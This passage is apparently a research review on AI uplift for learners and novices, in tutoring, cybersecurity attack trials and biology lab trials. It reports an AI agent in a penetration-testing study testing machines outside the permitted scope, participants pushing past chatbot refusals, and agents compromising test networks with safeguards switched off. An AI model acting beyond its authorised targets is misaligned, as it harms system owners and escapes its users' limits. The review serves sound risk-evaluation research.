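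If the people who ignored the AI were unusual, the people who asked it for answers may have been unusual too. They did about as well as everyone else on the pretest, which counts against a large difference in ability. But the pretest was three easy problems, and it would not have revealed who would lose interest by the fourteenth problem. Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison does not necessarily show cause and effect. The same warning applies to Shen and Tamkin's trial. As Yao (2026) notes in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, the developers who asked for explanations still learned the library and those who delegated the coding scored far lower, but both groups had chosen how to use the AI.

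A fairer test gives everyone the same AI and assigns some people at random to a version, or to instructions, that discourage them from simply taking answers. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four of them the steering raised later test scores:

- a tutor that withheld answers, in the Turkish trial (0.18 SD)
- written guidance on using AI (0.22 SD)
- a set sequence of prompts (0.78 SD)
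- a requirement to take notes (0.13 to 0.14 SD)

It did not in the other two. One tested a tutor that guided students through problems in stages, and they learned no more than students who used ChatGPT. In the other, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but did not raise their exam scores.

On balance these experiments favour the usual explanation, but they compare one way of using AI with another. The Turkish students with hints did better on the exam than those with plain GPT-4 but no better than those without AI, so steering can apparently prevent a loss without producing a gain. Steering also doesn't determine how actively a student thinks. Fan points out that one student can take hints passively while another gets a full answer and checks it carefully.

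Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to change people's behaviour by changing how many points they gave up for help. They gave 124 adults logic puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. During the middle part of the session, some could give up a fraction of a point to have the computer reveal where one object belonged, without explanation. The researchers measured how many objects people placed correctly per minute without help, before and after this part.

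| Help in the middle part | Average requests | Improvement, in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.95 |
| Expensive | 3.3 | 1.66 |
| Cheap | 6.7 | 1.32 |

The order is what one would expect if answers displace practice, but the statistical evidence for the differences is weak. The group with cheap help also ended up slower, but not less accurate. Among individuals, Wu and colleagues found that the number of requests did not predict improvement once they controlled for how long people had worked on a puzzle alone before asking. A student who struggles for ten minutes and then asks for the answer may therefore learn more than one who asks for a hint at once. This comparison was not randomised either, since people chose when to ask.

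Withholding answers can also go too far. In a semester-long trial with 329 students that Fan reviews, only 12.1% revised their work after feedback that contained only questions to reflect on, compared with 27.5% when the feedback also included instructions. Beginners often didn't know how to act on the questions.

The tasks also differed. Contractor and Reyes's students were learning facts and ideas that were new to them, which a chatbot explains well, and they had the same amount of time whether or not they used it. Liu and colleagues gave people routine practice in something most of them could already do, with no reward for getting it right. A chatbot can teach people less in that situation, and using it means they miss more practice. Differences like these may explain as much of the conflict between the results as the way people used the AI.

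Averages can also hide differences between learners, so an average effect of zero is little reassurance to a designer worried about what the ablest student might learn. Yao describes a three-month trial with patent lawyers in which junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average in a later task without it, but more of them did well and more did badly than among juniors who had never had the AI. Yao also followed 10,419 competitive programmers over several years, inferring AI use from patterns in their submissions, which is weaker evidence than a trial. Among ordinary users, those whose practice looked more like AI-assisted work improved slightly less, by about 6% of the average gain in ratings. There was no clear loss among those who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI.

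### A trial with security tasks

Nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics, writing and programming. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied two defensive security tasks at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Thirty-four people judged whether emails were phishing, fraudulent messages meant to trick readers into giving away passwords or money. Twenty-four people, a few of whom also did the first task, searched network traffic records for signs of a break-in. All participants worked partly alone and partly with a language model.

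People's average scores rose from 0.81 to 0.84 for phishing and from 0.65 to 0.77 for network traffic when they had the model's help, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms. To test whether people learned from the model, Tariq and colleagues randomly assigned the order in the phishing task, so that some people judged three emails with the model and then three alone. Their scores kept rising after the model was taken away, and the researchers concluded that working with it may have taught them something.

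It may have, but the people who started alone also improved, and no group judged all six emails without AI. Anyone might get better at spotting phishing after three examples, and the later emails might have been easier. In the network task everyone worked alone first, so there was no unaided test afterwards. In a questionnaire, 40% of that group reported learning a good deal, against 15% of the phishing group. But as Contractor and Reyes found, two groups can rate their knowledge equally and still score differently on a test. The trial is useful mainly as a design that others could improve by adding a group without AI and using more than three emails.

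### Why a good tutor is the likelier source

The trials suggest that, for lasting skills, an AI tutor that follows its rules deserves more attention than one that breaks them and hands over answers, which is what people tend to picture when they worry that a tutor will teach too much. People who took answers from an AI mostly learned less than they would have on their own. The signs of learning that lasted a week or carried over to the next topic come mainly from people who asked for explanations or had a tutor that made them work through their mistakes. SENSAI, the security tutor that guides students with probing questions, has instructions much like LearnLM's.

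If the result from the British schools applies to a class of thirty pupils, about three more of them would get the first question of the next topic right with tutoring like LearnLM's than with written hints, although nobody had taught them that topic. Eedi wanted its pupils to move on to the next topic, but in a security course it might be one the designer had decided to leave out.

No trial has shown gains that both extend to new topics and last. The British pupils answered a question on a new topic but were not tested on it again weeks later, and the gains that lasted a week were on material people had studied. The effect is also not unique to AI. Pupils taught by the human tutors in Britain did better on the next topic than those given written hints, though their advantage was about half that of the pupils taught by AI. A leaked answer can still do immediate harm, because someone who needs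 to break into a system only once doesn't need to remember how.

A designer could reduce the spread by making the tutor worse at teaching, for example by letting it give answers freely. Students would then be less likely to go beyond the syllabus, but they would also learn less of it.

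## Security trials: what novices can do with AI at hand

If an intruder can use AI during an attack, the help it gives him then matters more than the skill he retains afterward. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes an early experiment, from June 2023, in which people with varying technical experience played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines. The report also reviews published work and concludes that AI could help both skilled and unskilled attackers at certain stages, above all in deceiving people into giving away information or access.

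### RAND's trial of chatbots

Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND ran a randomised trial with 157 people for the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Only half of the participants could use AI. The researchers also sorted participants into skill tiers, from novices to "technical participants", some of whom had a background in security. The trial used leading 2025 models as chatbots: o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google.

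RAND's tasks, carried out on test systems, formed three attack chains, each a series of steps that add up to a complete attack. They covered working with networks, breaking into operating systems, and finding and using weaknesses in software. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the estimated increase in the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. The estimates for completing a chain were generally not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced them.

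It is tempting to conclude that beginners gain the most, but RAND calls the evidence for this limited, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose that 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and that 30% succeeded without it and 48% with it. (Only the 18-point gap comes from the trial.) The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one such trial to the next, would be

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 40) ≈ 0.107, or about 11 points.

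The 95% confidence interval would then run from about −3 to +39 points. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it subtracts one uncertain estimate from another. With 40 people in each of the four groups, the 13-point difference between the two uplifts would have a standard error of about 15 points.

Results on the harder attack chains cannot show whether AI helped people get part of the way, because failing at the last step counts the same as failing at the first. They do give some idea of the risk at the time, since almost none of the participants could complete these chains with eight hours and a leading chatbot.

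Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These estimates were not statistically significant either. They may be too low, because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would make the AI group slower on average.

### Getting people started

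Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most on the first questions in a chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift, in contrast to "execution" uplift, which applies across all the tasks.

Take an invented chain of five questions. Without AI, half of the novices get past the first question, and 70% of those who reach each later question get past that one too. The share who finish is

0.5 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 12%.

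If AI raises the success rate on the first question from 50% to 80% and leaves the four later ones at 70%, 0.8 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 19% finish. If it instead leaves the first question at 50% and raises success on each later one from 70% to 79%, 0.5 × 0.79⁴ ≈ 19% finish. A researcher who counted only finishers could not tell whether the AI had helped many more people start the attack or helped the same people get further.

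RAND attributes the early uplift to AI giving novices some mixture of foundational skills and motivation to continue, which is roughly what a good teacher does in the first week of a course. Someone who has had the basics explained can use them on the next question without asking again, while someone who only gets help with execution needs it at every step. If RAND is right, some novices learned something during the session, even though the trial was designed to measure attacks and didn't include a tutor.

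Another possible explanation is that a 2025 chatbot could answer the early questions, which tend to be easier, but not the later ones. The uplift would then be concentrated at the start even if participants had copied every answer and learned nothing. Researchers could test this by taking the AI away from half of the group after the first question and seeing whether they kept pace with the rest.

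Attackers' extra persistence may not last without the AI either. RAND advises companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer because they have AI, but people in an earlier trial gave up on fraction problems sooner after losing their AI assistant.

Of the roughly 78 participants with AI, half (around 39) had the model refuse a request at some point, and 40% of those (around 16) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial measured uplift from chatbots with their safeguards on. The refusals slowed participants down, so the same models might have helped more without safeguards. It is hard to say how much more, because the people who met refusals may also have been the ones asking for the most direct help.

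### Understanding an unfamiliar program

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. Defenders do it to study malicious software, and attackers do it to look for weaknesses. For *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Basque, Doria and colleagues gave 24 novices and 24 experts two practice programs each. Everyone had AI for one program, chosen at random, but not for the other. Participants explained in writing how someone could capture a flag, without having to do it themselves, and two researchers scored the explanations from 0 to 8.

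The main result concerns the "understanding rate":

understanding rate = score ÷ minutes spent

Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, a rise of about 98% before rounding. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. The experts' rate hardly changed. Novices with AI did not differ statistically from experts, but with 24 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

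A higher rate does not necessarily mean deeper understanding. Someone who stops after ten minutes with two points scores 0.20 points per minute, while someone who explains everything in eighty minutes scores 0.10. An attacker who needs the whole explanation would be better off with the second result. The doubling therefore shows that novices achieved more per minute, which matters less when they have plenty of time.

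The novices already had some experience. They reported an average of two years of reverse engineering, compared with six for the experts, and the researchers had looked for people who already used AI in this work. That experience may have helped them use the AI's answers, since a summary of what part of a program does is useful to someone who knows what to look for next.

The novices also varied widely. When Basque and colleagues ranked all participants by understanding rate on the program they worked on with AI, novices made up five of the top ten and nine of the bottom ten. Neither previous experience using AI for reverse engineering nor the number of questions people asked made a detectable difference, but timing seemed to matter. Nine of the top ten asked the AI all their questions about a part of the program the first time they looked at it, then worked on their own. People who kept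 coming back to ask about the same part did worse, but they may have kept asking because they were stuck.

AI also misled some participants. Three described a nonexistent weakness that the AI had suggested, and each spent more than three times the average time on the part of the program where it was supposed to be. But misunderstandings were no more common in write-ups by people with AI than in the rest, with ten in each group. The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the rate of false leads is weak evidence about current models.

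Analysts usually give each part of a program a descriptive name once they have worked out what it does. People who chose more of these names themselves understood more, but there was no such relation for names the AI supplied, a pattern that resembles the learning trials. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces the analyst to commit to an idea of what the code does. It's also possible that people who understand a program find its parts easier to name.

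Basque and colleagues randomised the order of the programs, so some participants worked with AI first and then without it. Their second session comes close to a test of what they had learned, but the researchers regarded any carry-over as a nuisance and chose two very different programs to prevent it. Nobody worked on both programs without AI, so a good second performance could have come from ordinary practice.

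### Eight hours inside a practice network

In a penetration test, a client pays someone to look for ways into its systems. There is no flag to confirm success, and the tester has to work out where to look, whether a weakness is real and which machines she has permission to touch.

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and paired them by their experience of this work. They gave an AI agent to one randomly chosen person in each pair, and everyone had eight hours on identical copies of a practice network. The agent was Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers chose this model partly because it seldom refused permitted work. Security experts scored each confirmed weakness from 1 point, for information with no demonstrated impact, to 8, for complete control of a machine or its main function.

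The people with AI confirmed more weaknesses, on more machines, than those without it, and more of them got results in the internal part of the network, which outsiders could not reach directly. But the highest score went to someone working without AI. Yu and colleagues noticed that people using the same AI tended to follow similar routes unless they redirected it. An unusually good tester might do better by choosing her own route.

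The researchers also let the agent work alone with the same time and permissions, as critics of human–AI experiments recommend. It never gained a foothold on an internal machine, so the people in the AI group had contributed something the agent could not. Together they intervened 1,131 times, about once every eight or nine minutes per person, to approve a step, correct a mistake or redirect the agent. But the comparison rests on one run with one model, and OpenAI's later models did far better alone on AISI's test network.

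Testing outside the permitted area rose sharply in the AI group, even with a person in charge. This is serious for a hired tester. Yu and colleagues found that the AI's judgement of which targets were allowed could change during the test, sometimes because of what the person had told it. A student who practises with such an agent could end up testing systems without permission, even if she learned nothing extra and meant no harm.

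None of the reports on these trials, by RAND, Basque and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues, describes a later session in which participants tried again without AI. The idea that RAND's novices got further because they picked up foundational skills therefore remains a reasonable guess.

### Competitions

Hacking competitions involve far more people than any trial, but teams choose whether to use AI. Hack The Box, which runs some of the largest competitions, sells training for security staff and for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in finding that both matter.

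A three-day hacking contest in November 2025 had 36 challenges. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that the teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was only 1.69.

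The competition can't settle who benefits most from AI, because nobody assigned the agents at random. Its results suggest that AI helps ordinary teams more than excellent ones, as do RAND's 18 and 5 points. But if many of the 958 teams entered casually and solved very little, they would lower the average for teams without AI, and the ratio would be high even if agents had helped nobody. IT Brief New Zealand's account of the same contest describes large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones.

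A team without AI was the only one to finish all 36 challenges, and the best team with AI finished 32. This headline result is also less impressive than it sounds, because there were eight times as many teams without AI. If agents made no difference and every team were equally likely to win, a team without AI would win about 89% of the time (958 of the 1,078 teams).

At a later Hack The Box competition, in 2026, strong teams were the most likely to use an agent. Pogorelec counts agents in 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100, so only 16 of the next 75 had one. Agents may have helped those teams reach the top, or the best teams may adopt new tools first. The typical solve also came after 13.8 hours of competition, compared with 26 two years earlier. Hack The Box warns in *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* that this does not mean competitors had become 47% more skilled, because the challenges,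 the competitors and their preparation had also changed.

### The same challenges, with agents

A few months after its trial ended, RAND gave the same challenges to AI agents. Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code with two models that anyone could pay to use, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, and the whole set cost less than $20. They solved even the challenges that nearly all of the human participants, including technical people, had failed to solve after eight hours with a chatbot.

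RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. This is an inference, since the researchers ran the agents themselves and did not recruit novices. A novice might choose the wrong target, misread a message or stop too early. But RAND's requests required no security knowledge, so the task seems to need little skill, and a chatbot can help with the installation.

The retest has a flaw that may have made some of the challenges look easier than they were. At least once, an agent saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had already made on the system. RAND treats this as a finding in its own right, because real systems that have been broken into and only partly repaired might offer a later attacker the same shortcut. It also means that not every agent started from scratch, though this probably explains little of the gap between people who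 failed over a few hours and agents that solved every challenge.

Uplift looks quite different in the two studies. A chatbot user's own ability limited the result, whereas a novice and an expert who type the same request into an agent should get much the same outcome. If RAND repeated its original trial with agents, it might well find that novices get an enormous uplift without learning anything.

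### AISI's test networks

AISI tests agents on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In its older ranges, the attacker started with access to the network, which contained weaknesses to find. *The International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by TechInformed, still held that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, became the first to complete a range called The Last Ones, and progress since then has been quick.

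| Test network | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The results for The Last Ones and Cooling Tower come from AISI's earlier testing. AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no planted route to compromise. The two successful models, both from OpenAI, found their own way in and took control of the fictional company's research systems without human help.

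*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), citing AISI's technical paper, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to crack the range, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

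AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public might not get the same result from the versions they use. The network was also less well protected than a careful company's would be, with automated defences but no security staff to watch for intruders or respond to an attack. One of its usual protections was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Zorz also notes that the network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, which is now unusual.

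Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on testing, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult class.

### Whether the person's skill still matters

The agent results can support the view that a learner's own ability is becoming less important. If a model can break into a network alone, it makes little difference whether the person who started it has taken a security course. The rival view is that agents make skill more valuable, because somebody has to direct them and notice when they are wrong. Haris Pylarinos, the head of Hack The Box, argues for this, and so would most of the 167 people with penetration-testing experience whom Yu and colleagues surveyed. In that survey, 85% said they would keep a person involved even if an AI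 were technically able to do the job alone. Many of them do this work for a living, which may have influenced their answer.

Much of the evidence that people contribute something comes from weaker AI. The false leads in the reverse-engineering trial came from models of GPT-4o's generation, and the agent that could not get inside the practice network without help was not one of the leading models of late 2026. According to Yu and colleagues' summary, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, a study of a live contest, also found that knowledge of security and of language models affected how well people worked with AI. It is unclear whether that holds for an agent that needs hardly any guidance. The person's skill now matters very little when the task has a fixed goal and nobody is guarding the system.

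Skill still matters when the task itself doesn't show whether the agent has succeeded. The person then has to judge whether a reported weakness is real, whether it is worth reporting and whether the agent has done anything it wasn't permitted to do. Yu and colleagues conclude that AI increases the need for this kind of judgement. But these are mostly the concerns of a hired tester. An attacker has no permission to exceed and no client to report to, and he learns that a weakness isn't real when it fails to let him in. So the skills that remain most useful alongside an agent may help defenders more than attackers.

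None of these trials measured the other kinds of judgement attackers need, such as whom to attack, how to avoid being noticed and how to profit from the result. RAND wants future tests to include active defenders who can detect an intruder and respond, and it points out that tests of attack alone leave out any help AI gives defenders. An agent that does little to avoid detection might do very well on an unguarded network and badly on a guarded one, though an experienced attacker could make up some of the difference.

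This means a student may be able to attack a poorly protected system successfully without the little extra knowledge an AI tutor could give her. She could have an AI agent do it for a few dollars, if she found one that wouldn't refuse. Restricting the best commercial models may only delay this. AISI found in 2025 that models anyone can download were six to ten months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks, and it later measured a smaller gap. It cautions, however, that downloadable models may not match the most recent advances as quickly.

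The extra knowledge could still matter if it lets a student redirect an agent that is stuck. Together they might break into systems that neither could alone, as some of Yu and colleagues' participants apparently did. AISI says that a person steering the models might improve on their results, but it did not test this or measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A useful trial would give the same up-to-date agent to complete beginners and to students who had finished a security course, then have both groups attack a network that people were defending. If the students did no better than the beginners, there would be much less reason to worry about what the course had taught them.

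## Biology trials: the same question in the laboratory

Researchers have run more uplift trials in biology than in security, largely because governments and AI companies worry that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. Laboratory trials should also show whether AI gives people knowledge faster than skill, because a beginner can memorise how to keep cells alive in a dish and still kill them.

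### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half were randomly assigned to use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers.

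Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Active Site preregistered the trial, recording its design and main outcome in advance. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

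The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

AI looked more useful on the smaller measures. In cell culture (growing cells and keeping them alive), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% respectively (P = 0.025), though this was one favourable result among several comparisons. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

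Hong and colleagues then broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people got past each. The AI group was ahead on 21. Like the novices in RAND's security trial, people with AI were more likely to get started, even when they did not finish.

### What the trial could have missed

Nine successes in total are too few to support firm conclusions. Active Site had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and both groups fell far short. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, was about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3.

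Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an internet group at 6.6% has odds of 0.066 / 0.934 ≈ 0.071. Doubling the odds gives 0.141, which corresponds to a success rate of

0.141 / 1.141 ≈ 12%.

Tripling the odds of completion would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 17%. So if AI had raised it to 12%, the trial would have missed the effect nearly two-thirds of the time.

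After seeing the results, the researchers chose a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. With it, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, and a threefold benefit is unlikely given the data.

That was still less than most people had predicted. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and specialists for estimates before the results were known. The median estimates were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, mainly because they thought novices would do well even without AI.

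### Questions answered at a computer

A study of work done entirely on computers found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. With AI they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts without AI for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of those four.

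*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%. That is a ratio of about 3.4, so the 4.16 figure presumably includes some statistical adjustment. The uplift is about 12 percentage points, and novices with AI still got most of the problems wrong.

The study's design was also messier than Active Site's. Much of the evidence comes from only ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, who answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having AI and not having it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one coding task each. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have done better with more time.

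Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who used them. The novices must have overruled correct answers or asked worse questions than the researchers did. This casts doubt on how much they had learned, since someone who understood the material should not have lowered the model's score. The models had their usual safeguards, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

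The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's institute, UK AISI, gives a similar result for written laboratory instructions. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure of a group using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which is a different claim. If 20% of people succeeded without AI, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise the success rate to 54%, or 2.7 times the original rate.

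Transformer also quotes the institute's finding that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. That doesn't contradict Active Site's result, because a novice's success with AI is evidence of uplift only if similar novices fail without it. More than half of Active Site's internet group succeeded at cell culture, which experts had expected to be difficult.

### Earlier studies

Most trials before 2026 were small and evaluated written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares these trials with Amazon's own large study.

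| Study | Participants | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Written plans | No significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written answers | At most mild uplift, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 per group | Written plans | Scores 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |
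| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | Trend in favour of AI, too small to judge |
| Amazon, 2026 | 139 in the biology part | Written plans | No material uplift |

The table shows no steady rise over time. The models improved, but the studies also differed in their participants and scoring methods, and ratios from groups of eight or ten people can vary widely by chance.

Amazon called an improvement material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range. In 19% of the biology cases, its graders judged the model's instruction as good as or better than that of an experienced educator with a doctorate, yet people using the model did not write materially better plans than people using a search engine. Expert-level explanations did not make beginners good planners, at least over a day or two.

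Companies still run very small trials. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 trial that tested whether a new model, Beam, helped novices more than an existing one by having 20 participants write plans. The report concludes that neither model offers material uplift, but notes that one outlier affected the scores and that the result was not statistically significant. A trial with 20 participants is too small to rule out a worrying effect.

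### Why the results differ

The usual explanation for the gap between 4.16 on a computer and no clear gain in the laboratory is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A biologist, for example, can see that cells look unhealthy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos study, argues that untrained people are often held back more by a lack of skill than by a lack of knowledge. Experienced scientists seem to run into the same limit. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI widely but get less help from it in the laboratory.

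Both groups of Active Site's participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This gives the explanation some support, since a video can show a movement that text describes badly. But novices did much better than expected at cell culture, which depends heavily on tacit skills. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that “tacit knowledge” covers almost any know-how, including basic skills that a beginner can pick up, and that inexperience is therefore a poor safeguard.

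Wrong advice from the AI accounts for some of the failures too. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for one task. It began with choosing materials and a method, which people could do entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, because their requests included the right ones. The notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use the right materials with a suitable method, and 12 people succeeded.

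Poor manual skill looks like the main obstacle if the success rate is 12 of 56 (21%), but counting 12 of 29 (41%) suggests that much of the failure came earlier. The 29 may have been unusually careful, so the rest might not have done as well even with good advice. But the models had often recommended the wrong choice, and this was the only one of the five tasks that the AI group did not complete more often than the internet group. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

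How people used the AI probably also mattered. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph is the obvious way to show a chatbot what went wrong in a dish. Yet neither the number of images nor the amount of text exchanged with the models predicted success at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Students without AI in Contractor and Reyes's learning trial also overestimated its benefit.

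The two studies also set very different standards for success. Zhang and colleagues scored answers to individual problems, while Active Site's main outcome required participants to complete three difficult, multistep tasks. A trial that measured only cell culture, or only how far participants got, would have reported a more favorable result for AI.

Another problem is that models change during a long trial. Companies launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks, according to a post by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests are still informative.

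### What carries over to security

RAND's security trial suggests that Zhang and colleagues' large ratio is not the better guide to security work, even though that work happens on a computer. The trial's novices worked entirely on computers, and nearly all of them still failed the harder attacks. Like the laboratory tasks, those attacks required many steps in a row, so the length of a task may explain part of the gap that people attribute to tacit knowledge.

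Practice, however, is far cheaper in security. A mistake in the laboratory can take days to show and can use up materials, whereas a student with a practice system can try something, see it fail and try again within a minute. Suppose that each attempt at a task has a 5% chance of success without AI and 10% with it, and that attempts are independent. After five attempts, the chances of having succeeded are

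1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% without AI and 1 − 0.90⁵ ≈ 41% with it.

Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success without AI and a 10% chance with it, and attempts are independent. After a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success is above 99% in both cases. AI would then make almost no difference to who eventually succeeds, but it would halve the average number of attempts needed from 20 to 10. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failure or repeat the same error. Still, a security trial that counts only successes after a long session could miss most of AI's contribution, and one with a short time limit could make that contribution look permanent. Being able to make many attempts quickly is less of an advantage against a guarded system, since each failure may alert a defender.

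Quick feedback also limits the damage from bad advice. Active Site's novices could spend days on a choice that was wrong from the start, but a security student who runs a faulty suggestion often learns at once that it doesn't work. A tutor that sees the student's work automatically, as SENSAI does, can also detect the failure without her having to send a picture. If poor advice and poor information held back AI in the laboratory, a security tutor should teach more effectively than the laboratory results imply, both within the syllabus and beyond it.

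Security students may also benefit more than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training could gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience changed the effect of AI on cell culture, but this was a weak test because nearly all their participants had very little experience.

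The laboratory has one advantage for studying learning. The chatbot could not handle the cells, so every participant who succeeded at cell culture had done the work herself, though she might still have needed the AI for instructions next time. In security, by contrast, an agent may have done all the work for a novice who completes a task.

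## AI tutors observed in cybersecurity courses

Records of a student's conversations with a tutor give a better idea of how much of a security exercise she did herself than her solution alone, because they contain what she tried, what she asked and how the tutor replied. The largest published set of these records comes from SENSAI, the tutor that guides students with probing questions. Tompkins and colleagues studied its use at Arizona State University during the spring 2025 semester.

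### A semester with SENSAI

The 15-week online course had nine modules, from the Linux command line to flaws in how programs handle memory. Its 396 capture-the-flag challenges counted for 80% of the grade. Of the 720 students enrolled, 309 used the tutor, completed a survey and agreed to share their records. Most had known little or nothing about security beforehand. They sent 142,526 queries in 25,261 conversations, covering 383 of the challenges.

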